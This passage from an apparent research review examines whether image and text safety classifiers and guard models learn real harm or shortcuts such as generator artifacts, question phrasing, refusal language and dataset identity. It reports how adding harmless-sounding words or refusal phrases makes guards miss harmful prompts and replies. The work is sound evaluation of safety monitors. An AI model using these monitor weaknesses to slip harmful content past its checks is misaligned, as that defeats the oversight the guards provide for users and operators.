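They tested both features on 40 natural images, half sexual and half violent, that the relevant classifiers had labelled correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to repaint each image "in the style of oil painting" at six strengths, from 0.1 to 0.6. They also made grid versions with 4, 9 and 16 parts. They checked by eye whether the repainting had changed the content, and kept 17 of the originals and their 153 variations. NSFW_Detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger and as the grids had more parts.

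This experiment comes close to changing the source while keeping the harm the same, but it mainly shows that style and layout matter. A developer can make a grid from a photograph without using a generator, so the mistakes on grids are hard to attribute to generator artifacts. The repainted images come from a generator, but images at all six strengths pass through the same decoder, which leaves a trace even when the repainting is faint. If that trace alone had misled the classifiers, accuracy should have dropped at the lowest strength and then stayed about the same.

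A copy passed through the encoder and decoder without repainting would have separated the two effects, but the researchers didn't include one. Their choice of originals also exaggerates the decline. The classifiers had labelled every original correctly, so changing a borderline image could only make the results worse. The experiment also covered only classifiers trained on natural images. Running MultiHeaded on the same 17 originals and their repainted versions would have tested whether training on generated images makes a classifier depend on them.

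### Training on both sources

Qu and colleagues conclude that developers should include generated images in their training data. They did so themselves by fine-tuning LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench to create PerspectiveVision. On the remaining 20%, PerspectiveVision had an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. On five outside datasets, it averaged 0.836 and GPT-4V averaged 0.830.

One of those outside datasets was the set of 800 generated images used to train MultiHeaded. PerspectiveVision scored 0.675 on it and GPT-4V scored 0.577, which was PerspectiveVision's largest advantage on any of the five datasets. The researchers plausibly credit the generated images in its training data, but they didn't train a second version on natural images alone. The lead researcher had also helped create the 800-image dataset, so PerspectiveVision may have benefited from learning similar labels.

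Tests on familiar data can be misleading. The researchers also trained small classifiers on top of CLIP, a simpler design than PerspectiveVision. These classifiers reached an F1 of 0.859 on the UnsafeBench test images, higher than PerspectiveVision. Their F1 fell to 0.365 on Q16's training set, which comes from a different source and uses moral ratings as labels, while PerspectiveVision's was 0.557.

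UnsafeBench may also be less balanced as a training set than it looks. Overall, generated images make up 55% of its unsafe images and 47% of its safe ones, so an image's source reveals little about its label. But in the political category, they make up 65% of the unsafe images and 30% of the safe ones. In the category for conspiracy theories and similar deception, they make up 24% of the unsafe images and 60% of the safe ones. A classifier trained on this data could learn to rate a generated image as more likely to be unsafe when it shows a politician and less likely when it shows a UFO. The researchers give a single F1 for the mixed test set, so their results can't show whether PerspectiveVision learned this.

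### ShieldGemma 2 on its own test and on UnsafeBench

*ShieldGemma 2* trained its classifier on both web images and images made by Imagen, Google's image generator. The generated set has about 10,000 images for each of three policies, which cover sexual, dangerous and violent content. A text classifier selected the 120,000 web images from their captions, keeping those with at least a 10% estimated chance of breaking a policy. Another Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, then labelled the training images. The paper doesn't report what share of each source Gemini labelled as harmful, so the strength of the correlation between source and label is unknown.

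The developers tested the classifier on about 500 generated images per policy, made with a process similar to the one used for the training images. They also tested it on 603 natural and generated images from UnsafeBench, which they relabelled under their own policies. The table shows F1 for sexual content, with all four models using the same policy.

| Model | Developers' own generated images | Relabelled UnsafeBench | Change |
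|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.886 | 0.642 | −0.244 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.803 | 0.571 | −0.232 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.825 | 0.504 | −0.321 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.800 | 0.421 | −0.379 |

ShieldGemma 2's drop doesn't by itself show that it learned Imagen's artifacts, because the other three models fell by similar or larger amounts without training on these Imagen images. Gemma 3 is the most informative comparison because ShieldGemma 2 is a fine-tuned version of it. Fine-tuning raised F1 by 0.061 on the developers' own images and by 0.138 on UnsafeBench. If the classifier had mainly learned artifacts, we would expect fine-tuning to help less on UnsafeBench.

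The smaller share of harmful images probably explains much of the drop here too. In the developers' own test, 39% of the images were harmful. Relabelling UnsafeBench under a narrower policy left far fewer harmful images, though the developers don't give the number. ShieldGemma 2's precision and recall on the first test imply that it caught 90% of the harmful images and wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. At those rates, its F1 would be 0.64 if 8% of the images were harmful. The same calculation gives Gemma 3 an F1 of 0.48, close to its actual score of 0.504.

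For violence and dangerous content, so few harmful images remained that the developers reported false alarms instead of F1. ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 4.1% of harmless images under the violence policy and 11.3% under the dangerous content policy, compared with about 10% and 9% in the developers' own test. Adding photographs to the test therefore didn't cause a large increase in false alarms. Gemma 3's false alarm rate for violence rose from about 11% to 43%, so ShieldGemma 2's fine-tuning seems to have helped with harmless images from outside the developers' own generator. ShieldGemma 2 also caught all of the few dangerous images, while Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini caught 80%.

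None of this rules out the possibility that the classifier learned to associate Imagen's artifacts with harm. Such a classifier would miss harmful photographs, but the developers combined photographs and generated images in every UnsafeBench score. They could check for this by splitting the 603 images by source, although there may be too few harmful images in each group for a reliable answer.

### Four classifiers on millions of images

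In *No Safe Dose*, a study of how harmful training images affect image generators, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four classifiers on both kinds of image. They used 7.94 million images generated by FLUX and Midjourney and 1.5 million photographs from the web.

| Classifier | Generated images flagged | Photographs flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 0.94% | 1.3 |
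| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.72% | 1.07% | 1.6 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 2.43% | 1.18% | 2.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.76% | 3.38% | 3.8 |

All four classifiers flagged generated images more often, and they agreed with each other more on photographs. About 94% of the photographs passed all four, compared with 84% of the generated images. Most of the disagreement came from Meta's Llama Guard 3, which flagged about one generated image in eight.

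A difference in strictness between the classifiers wouldn't by itself make the ratio vary from 1.3 to 3.8. Either Llama Guard 3 responds to something about generated images themselves, or these collections contain many of the kinds of images that only Llama Guard 3 flags as harmful, such as fantasy battles. The two collections depict different subjects and nobody labelled them by hand, so the results can't establish which explanation is right or which classifier was more accurate.

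In a more controlled comparison from the same study, Friedrich and colleagues saved copies of an image generator at several points during training and gave each copy the same 4,000 prompts, most of them written to produce harmful images. The generator's training data contained no images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe. LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the images from the copy saved after 25,000 training steps, but only 15.6% from the copy saved after 100,000. A repeat with a different random starting point gave 28.8% and 15.6%.

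The prompts, the generator's design and the training data were the same, so the change in flags came from how the generator drew the pictures. LlavaGuard may have flagged the flaws of a half-trained generator as harmful. The researchers saw something like this when they fine-tuned another model for too long and its images degraded "into artifacts that trip the judge". But people can also see distorted bodies as injured, so some of the early pictures may have been more disturbing. Without human labels, we can't tell which flags were correct.

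Flaws don't always lead a classifier to flag an image. After only 12,500 steps, the generator produced noise, and LlavaGuard flagged none of it. Leng and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service classified 99.4% of damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. Those images contained black patches, unreadable text or meaningless pixels. A flaw probably raises the score only when it resembles something the classifier has learned to associate with harm.

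### Tests on newer generators

If classifiers learn the artifacts of older generators, they should do badly on images from new ones. Several tests from 2026 report poor results. Leng and colleagues compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 images generated by two recent versions of Stable Diffusion and five models that combine language and image generation. OpenAI's service agreed with the human labels on 89.2% of the images, MultiHeaded on 73.5% and Stable Diffusion's filter on 59.0%. MultiHeaded's lower score could reflect its age, its small training set or unfamiliar artifacts. The filter mainly detects sexual content, so it was bound to miss many images in a test that also covered violence, hate and politics.

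Scores were much lower in *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five harm classifiers on 500 harmful images from current generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, and on 200 harmless images of the same types. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6% of the harmful images and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so its decisions were no better than guessing. LlavaGuard flagged 1.6% of the harmful images, and Shieldstral, the best of the five, flagged 44.0%.

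These low scores probably have little to do with artifacts. The benchmark covers images that are harmful because of what they help someone do, such as forged documents or diagrams of dangerous procedures, and most of them contain no nudity or gore. The evidence of harm was visible in the images, but the classifiers had mostly learned to detect other features. Zhu and colleagues improved the results without changing the images or training a new model. They had GPT-5.4 check separately for harmful content, real potential for harm and visual features that made the harm easier, instead of giving a single verdict under a general policy. The share of harmful images it detected rose from 62.6% to 90.8%, with no false alarms in either case.

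*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested more familiar kinds of harm. A language model turned news captions into harmful prompts, five image generators produced images from them, and people labelled 1,500 of the images. The table gives the AUROC of three classifiers.

| Classifier | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
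| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The researchers suggest that these systems miss harmful images partly because their developers trained them mainly on natural images. ShieldGemma 2 doesn't fit this explanation. Its developers included tens of thousands of generated images in its training data, yet it had the lowest score in both columns.

For sexual content, ShieldGemma 2 did no better than chance at any threshold. A classifier that had learned only how Imagen depicts sexual content might fail this way on other generators' images. But in the study by Friedrich and colleagues, ShieldGemma 2 flagged 22.9% of the images from a generator trained on unfiltered data, close to LlavaGuard's 20.6%, so it can respond to images from an unfamiliar generator. The chance-level result may also be partly due to how the researchers ran the classifier. Testing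 it on sexual photographs with the same settings would help show whether the generators were the problem, but the researchers report classifier results only for generated images.

The study does allow a comparison between generators, since all five received the same kinds of prompts. The next table compares FLUX.1-dev with AbsoluteReality, a community model that its makers advertise as able to produce sexual images. The share that people considered harmful is based on 50 sampled images per generator and prompt type, and the share that OpenAI's service flagged is based on the full set.

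| Generator | Sexual prompts: harmful according to people | Sexual prompts: flagged | Gore prompts: harmful according to people | Gore prompts: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbsoluteReality | 54.0% | 45.8% | 84.0% | 19.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 66.0% | 10.4% | 94.0% | 53.8% |

OpenAI's service flagged most of the harmful sexual images from AbsoluteReality but few of the violent ones, and the reverse was true for FLUX. If a generator's artifacts simply raised or lowered every image's score, the service should have done well or badly on both kinds of harm from the same generator. The results fit better with differences in how each generator depicts each subject. For example, AbsoluteReality may produce more explicit nudity and FLUX more graphic wounds. So a classifier's performance on a new generator may depend heavily on which subjects the generator depicts well, even if artifacts don't affect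 the classifier's scores.

The same study also found what looks like the reverse of the shortcut, with harmful content affecting the detection of generated images. Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran generated-image detectors on their 1,500 images and compared the scores by how harmful people considered each image. All the images were generated, so an ideal detector would score them all highly. Four detectors trained on harmless images scored the most extreme images lower than the safe ones. SPAI's average score, for example, fell from 87.6% to 79.9%.

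Another version of SPAI was further trained on social media images, some of them explicit. Its average score rose from 81.4% for safe images to 97.3% for extreme ones, and two other detectors with the same extra training showed a similar rise. The researchers treat this as an improvement, and it may be one, but the detectors may also have learned to associate explicit content with generated images. If so, they would wrongly flag explicit photographs as generated. The researchers report no detector scores for photographs, so their results can't show whether this happens.

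## Do text safety classifiers learn harm or the habits of their training data?

Text safety classifiers partly learn harm and partly learn patterns specific to their training data. Several guard models react to wording that has little to do with harm, such as whether a request is a question or a command, but one of them catches most harmful prompts whose wording looks safe. The evidence is more direct than for images because researchers can change a text's wording while keeping its meaning almost the same. However, much of it concerns patterns in whole datasets, and only some of those patterns come from a generator.

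### What a language model leaves in its text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each chatbot to predict which one had written a reply. It was right for 97.1% of new replies, compared with 20% for guessing. To find out which features of the replies revealed their source, they altered the replies and trained a new classifier on each version.

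| Version of the replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only (headings, bold, lists and so on) | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph by another model | 58.1% |

Much of the signal was in word choice. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The first token of a reply (a word or part of one) was distinctive enough to give about 50% accuracy. Tone differed too, as ChatGPT tended towards detailed explanation and Claude towards short, direct answers. Length mattered less, since accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the researchers asked four smaller models to keep their replies under 100 words.

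The results for paraphrases and translations suggest that a developer can't remove a generator's traces by having a second model rewrite the text. Even a summary keeps some of them, probably because models differ in which details they include. An artifact of this kind is hard to separate from the content.

A new generator may also share artifacts with an older one if its developers trained it on the older one's text. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of one model, one on replies from Llama and the other on replies from Gemma. A classifier could then tell the two copies' replies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

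These experiments compare language models with each other, but human and generated text are also easy to tell apart. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports that a classifier using only short sequences of letters, words and parts of speech did about as well as neural networks at this task. Like the results on generated-image detectors, this shows only that a harm classifier could learn the source of a text.

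### Questions and commands

A generator given separate instructions for harmful and harmless prompts may use a different template for each. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found this in the training data of WildGuard, a guard model trained on large numbers of synthetic prompts. The harmless prompts were typically questions, such as requests for tips on a video game, while the harmful ones were typically commands to write something. Both classes contained synthetic prompts, so comparing the synthetic share of each class could easily have failed to reveal this difference.

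The researchers looked for words associated with each label using a measure called local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y)).

Here p(w, y) is how often word w occurs with label y, p(y | w) is the share of the word's occurrences that have that label, and p(y) is the label's share of all words. Suppose half of all words come from harmless prompts. A word that makes up 1% of the text and occurs in harmless prompts 90% of the time scores 0.009 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.005. A word that occurs only in harmless prompts but makes up just 0.01% of the text scores about 0.00007. The measure therefore gives more weight to common words, which affect many training examples. In WildGuard's data, the five most strongly linked to harmless prompts were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can".

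A correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this by having a language model edit texts to remove a suspicious pattern while preserving the meaning, then measuring how much a classifier's prediction changed. They trained two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs, labelled by whether one sentence supports or contradicts the other. BERT relied on nine of ten suspicious patterns, but RoBERTa relied on only six. On film reviews and similar texts, they found correlated patterns but no sign that the classifiers used them.

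Tasawong and colleagues therefore tested the guard models themselves. They made nonsense prompts by randomly drawing words from the 100 most associated with harm. As the number of these words increased, WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of the prompts than when the nonsense was made from other words. The researchers also appended words typical of harmless prompts to 683 harmful ones. WildGuard then missed up to 20 and NemoGuard up to 135. Based on their recall, WildGuard had missed about 5 of the original prompts and NemoGuard about 40, so both relied on vocabulary to some extent, but NemoGuard relied on it much more.

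Nonsense prompts are unlike the prompts guards receive in real use, so the study also compared six guards on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, the table shows how closely the vocabulary of the harmless prompts resembled that of WildGuard's training data, and how well WildGuard performed.

| Data | Harmless prompts: words linked to "harmless" | Harmless prompts: words linked to "harmful" | WildGuard's precision | WildGuard's recall |
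|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training set | 33.0% | 16.5% | – | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 99.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 99.0% |

WildGuard had its highest precision on XSTest, where the harmless prompts had almost the same mix of words as in training. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that it struggles with harmless prompts when that mix changes. But the other five guards also had higher precision on XSTest than on OR-Bench, so OR-Bench is probably harder or has a smaller share of harmful prompts. WildGuard's precision fell by 58.5 points from XSTest to OR-Bench, compared with 23 to 37 points for the others, so its training data may also have had an effect. The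 JailbreakBench result doesn't fit the word-mix explanation well, since its harmless prompts were the least like the training data and yet WildGuard's precision was higher there than on three of the other benchmarks.

WildGuard's results on the harmful prompts in XSTest are evidence that it does more than count words. On average, 36.2% of the words in these prompts were linked to harmless prompts and only 13.5% to harmful ones. A guard that relied only on vocabulary would have let most of them through, but WildGuard caught 91.5%.

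### A remedy that trades one error for another

The researchers also tried to remove the shortcut without retraining, using a method called counterfactual inference. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary. The guard's score for the shuffled prompt estimates how much the vocabulary alone contributes, and they subtracted part of this from the original score:

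corrected score = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X).

In this formula, f is the guard's output before it is converted to a probability, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on how many of the associated words the prompt contains. Suppose the guard gives a harmless command a log-odds of harm of 1.0, which is a probability of 0.73, and gives its shuffled version a log-odds of 2.0. If α × λ is 0.6, the corrected log-odds is −0.2, which is a probability of 0.45, so the guard no longer flags the command.

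Correcting for words linked to harm at α = 0.6 raised WildGuard's average precision over the six benchmarks from 69.2% to 72.7% and its F1 from 79.6% to 80.8%, but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 90.9%. Correcting for words linked to harmless prompts had the opposite effect, and at full strength it lowered F1 to 77.2%. Changing the threshold would also trade precision for recall, so these small changes don't show that the guard became better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Tasawong and colleagues recommend addressing the shortcut during training. *HaloGuard 1.0* tries to do this with paired harmful and harmless prompts.

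### Refusal phrases as a sign of safety

Guard models that screen replies can learn a different shortcut, treating refusal as a sign that a reply is harmless. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets used to train such guards. In WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, 10,651 of the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts were refusals, and all of those refusals were labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, used to train a family of guards called GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful".

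Developers often generate harmless replies for training data with safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful replies with models that lack safety training. A refusal phrase then predicts both the label and the kind of model that wrote the reply. These labels may all be correct, since a plain refusal is harmless. But the data contain few or no harmful replies that include refusal language, so training does little to teach a classifier to check the rest of a reply after it detects a refusal.

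Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six families to measure how often refusal language changed a verdict from harmful to harmless when the harmful content stayed the same. On one benchmark, refusal language changed WildGuard's verdict on 37.7% of harmful replies, compared with 0.7% for unrelated sentences. For the two GuardReasoner models, the figures were 21.7% and 16.0%, compared with 5.0% and 5.7% for unrelated sentences. The comparison with unrelated sentences shows that the guards were responding to the refusal and not just to extra text.

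Two guards trained on data from another collection, Aegis2, were much less affected, with rates of 5.6% and 4.9%, close to their rates for unrelated sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic harmless replies that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative. This more varied synthetic data may have weakened a shortcut that other synthetic data had created. But the guards also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their training, so the comparison can't establish this. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also had the shortcut, but outsiders can't trace its cause because the training data aren't public.

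The researchers repaired the guards without retraining them by switching off a small set of internal components that contributed to the shortcut. These made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they considered, depending on the guard. Across seven guards, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while average F1 on unaltered replies barely changed (75.3% to 75.0%). The guards recognised real refusals about as well as before, and they evidently still had at least some of the knowledge needed to judge the harmful content.

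This is one of the clearest cases of a text safety classifier relying on a habit of the models that wrote its training data. If different generators wrote the harmful and harmless replies, the generators' other differences, such as tone or favoured opening words, would also have predicted the label. Feng and colleagues tested only refusal language, so the generators' full effect could be larger.

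### Probes that respond to phrasing

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model and takes little compute to run. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes are also prone to shortcuts, even though the model has already processed the meaning of the text. They trained probes on seven language models, taking all the malicious prompts from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, so the source of a prompt predicted its label perfectly.

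On new prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate. On two unfamiliar datasets of malicious prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, they caught between 0% and 43.4%. Random guessing would have caught about half, so the probes must have classed many of the new malicious prompts as closer to their harmless training examples. One possible reason is that some of the malicious training prompts were questions, while the harmless ones came from a set of instructions. If so, the probes learned the reverse of WildGuard's association, since the same feature can indicate either label depending on how the developer assembled the data.

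A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases came close to the probes on familiar data, mostly exceeding 95% accuracy. This shows that vocabulary was enough to solve the task, but not that the probes relied on it. To test this more directly, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, depending on the model and datasets.

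GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench to remove the original phrasing, and the probes correctly classified between 82.7% and 100% of the paraphrases. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing of instructions. But the first rewriting prompt asked for replacement words that sounded like the originals, which can produce odd sentences, such as one about "lauder clothes", so paraphrasing may have helped partly by making the text normal again.

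The probes also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, three of the language models were at least 96.5% accurate on four of the datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. So the models could recognise the harm, but probes trained on two differently sourced datasets didn't draw on that ability.

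### Holding out a whole dataset

Using more datasets might solve the problem, since a probe can't then rely on the difference between just two. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include ordinary harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email), so the category is broader than harm in the usual sense.

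Fomin compared two ways of testing classifiers. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the pooled prompts into five parts, trains a classifier on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this for each part, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the researcher trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged one very small dataset with a similar one, which left 17 for this test.

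The main classifier was a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when it was tested on whole datasets left out of training. Given one harmless and one malicious prompt, it scored the harmless one as more malicious about 4 times in 1,000 in the first test and 88 times in 1,000 in the second. Probes on three other language models scored 0.998 to 0.999 in cross-validation and 0.829 to 0.920 on the held-out datasets. The probe with the best cross-validation score dropped almost as much as the Llama probe, so near-perfect results on familiar datasets are weak evidence of performance on new ones.

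Part of the drop may come from how AUROC was calculated. AUROC can't be calculated for a dataset with only malicious prompts, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets. Each dataset's scores came from a different classifier, and if those classifiers used different scales, pooling could lower AUROC even when each one ranked prompts well. But accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't require pooling, usually fell too. The table compares results on the official test splits of six datasets with results when each dataset was held out entirely, though the two columns use somewhat different samples of prompts.

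| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset used in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Six of the 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. A classifier could label prompts from these 11 datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. Another linear classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's internal features with 96.6% accuracy.

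But single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation. Fomin repeated the comparison on five datasets that contain both classes, and accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was held out. Including a sixth, BIPIA, which is 95.3% malicious, raises the gap to 41.1 points. Recognising a mixed dataset doesn't reveal the label of a prompt within it, so the probe must have lost something else, such as patterns that separate the two classes only in that dataset. It may also have lost examples of a particular kind of attack, or been tested on labels based on a different policy.

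One comparison suggests that unfamiliar content contributed. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. When Fomin held out one at a time, average accuracy on the two was 71.1%, but it fell to 44.6% when both were held out together. With only one held out, the probe could still learn this kind of harm from the other, although the two datasets may also share a writing style.

### Why the standard fixes failed

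Before training the probe, Fomin tried to remove dataset identity by deleting the 16 directions in the model's activations that best distinguished the datasets. This lowered average accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Deleting the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 points on a dataset of attacks through software tools.

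This seems to be because some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps identify an attack, which makes sense if each dataset specialises in one type. The activations have 4,096 dimensions, so 16 random directions would contain about 0.4% of the safety probe's weight, but the 16 dataset directions contained 9.2%.

Six other methods changed average accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points. They included training the probe to hide dataset identity, weighting datasets or attack types differently, and balancing the classes. Fomin did not tune these methods exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

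Fomin also looked for individual features that worked as shortcuts. For each feature j, the retention score is the smallest ratio of its weight without one dataset to its weight with all of them:

r_j = min over i of (w_j without dataset i) / w_j.

A feature's retention is the fraction of its weight that remains when one dataset is left out. If the weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06, retention is 0.03, so the feature's importance depends almost entirely on that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had retention below 0.5. Such a feature may be a harmless formatting quirk, or it may represent a real attack that only one dataset contains. Removing all 14 changed AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features took their place, so Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

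### A dataset is not a generator

A probe can recognise some of Fomin's datasets by their topic or layout, whoever or whatever wrote the text, so the results are not evidence that classifiers learn generator artifacts. The Enron dataset consists of company emails, and Mosscap consists of attempts to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Every Mosscap prompt includes the same instructions telling the chatbot to keep the password secret, and another dataset presents every attack as an email with a subject and a body.

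A dataset can be recognisable by its subject, template, source website or labelling policy, as well as by the generator that produced its text. A classifier can therefore do badly on a held-out dataset even if none of its training examples are synthetic. A dataset can also contain text from several generators, each of which may have contributed to many other datasets.

A classifier can also do well on a held-out dataset by recognising the style of the model that generated it. Suppose a developer has three harmful datasets, all written by the same language model, and three harmless ones written by people. If the developer holds out one harmful dataset, the training data still includes two by the same model. A classifier that learned that model's style would pass the test without learning anything about harm.

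Research on hate speech comes closer to comparing generators. *HateBench* (2025) tested hate speech detectors on text from several language models and found that they tend to be less effective on text from newer models. A follow-up, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), reports that most detectors did much worse on human-written samples than on generated ones. Reliance on generator artifacts could explain this gap, but the generated hate speech may also be more explicit. The human samples came from a separate dataset, so this comparison again changes the dataset along with the source. Some classifiers trained on generated text also transfer well to human writing.

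### When a language model supplies the labels

A language model can affect a classifier even if it writes none of the training examples. Developers often use one model to label training data for another, as Google did with Gemini for ShieldGemma 2. If the labelling model labels harmful text as safe because it is polite, the classifier will learn to do the same.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether 11 language models make such mistakes when they judge which of two replies is safer. They used replies to 576 prompts about topics such as self-harm and misinformation. In one test, they paired each reply with a copy that differed only superficially, such as by including an apology or a fake citation. The harmful content was the same, so the correct answer was a tie.

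Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which the altered copy won minus the share in which the original won. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 100 means the judge always preferred the altered copy. For apologies, GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, GPT-4o scored 83 and the larger Llama 3 model scored 66. Command R scored −49, so it tended to judge the apologetic version less safe, while the larger Command R Plus scored −2. Longer wording had much less effect, and fake citations usually made a reply seem less safe.

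Effects were smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared replies from two different models. Apologies changed a model's share of wins by up to 15 points, and the order of the replies changed it by up to 29. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The judges chose between two replies, whereas a labelling model usually assesses one at a time, so the effect on training labels could be larger or smaller.

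Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful replies, 200 of which include an apology. The labelling model wrongly marks half of the apologetic replies as harmless and labels the rest correctly. A guard that learns to reproduce the model's decisions will miss 100 harmful replies. If the same model labels the test set, those misses will count as correct, and the guard's recall will appear to be 100% when it is 90% overall and 50% on apologetic replies.

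Something similar may have happened in the HateBench follow-up. An OpenAI model helped label the new samples, and OpenAI's moderation service scored especially well on them. The researchers think this is probably because both systems come from OpenAI.

Checking a sample of the labels against human judgments may not reveal the problem. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if 80% of the safe replies in that sample contain an apology, a judge could agree with people by looking for apologies. In their tests, larger models agreed with human annotators more often but weren't consistently more robust to superficial changes.

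Combining several judges helped, especially when the researchers chose three that were relatively robust or had opposing biases. But apologies and the order of the replies still affected this group's judgments. Counting the synthetic examples in each class would not reveal these errors, because they can also occur in a dataset written entirely by people.

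## When does training on generated text work on human text?

Classifiers trained on generated text often work on human text when the same generators write both the harmful and the harmless examples, and when those examples cover the kinds of text the classifiers will be used on. One guard model learned to detect real attacks even though all its harmful training examples were synthetic and all its harmless ones were real, the design that most encourages a classifier to rely on the source of a text. But many of the successes are partial, and some of the tests could not have revealed every effect of relying on the source.

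### When every harmful example is synthetic

In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained guard models for two financial applications at JPMorgan Chase. One guard looks for prompt injections in questions to a search engine for financial reports, and the other looks for off-topic questions to a chatbot about cash management. The harmless training examples were real user queries and a language model wrote all the harmful ones, so the source of an example predicted its label perfectly. The injection guard had 500 examples of each kind, and the off-topic guard had 250 of each.

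The test queries were all real. The injection test had 467 safe and 114 unsafe queries, and the off-topic test had 154 safe and 46 unsafe. A guard that recognised only the source of a query would label them all safe. On the injection test it would be right 80% of the time, but its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) would be only 0.45, because it would never find an unsafe query.

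| Guard | Injections: macro F1 | Injections: accuracy | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything safe | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-1B before training | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 with a written prompt | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Trained on data generated in one pass | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-1B trained on the final Fence data | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

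The injection guard clearly learned more than the source, since its accuracy and macro F1 together imply that it caught at least three quarters of the real injections. The heart-scan network described earlier failed almost completely under the same perfect correlation. One likely reason for the difference is that Gemma had already learned a lot about language, and injections are often easy to recognise from their wording.

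The off-topic result is much weaker. Judging by its scores, the guard caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 others. It had learned something about the topic, but labeling every query safe would have been slightly more accurate. Because the test included only 46 off-topic queries, the true share the guard catches could plausibly be anywhere from a third to more than 60%.

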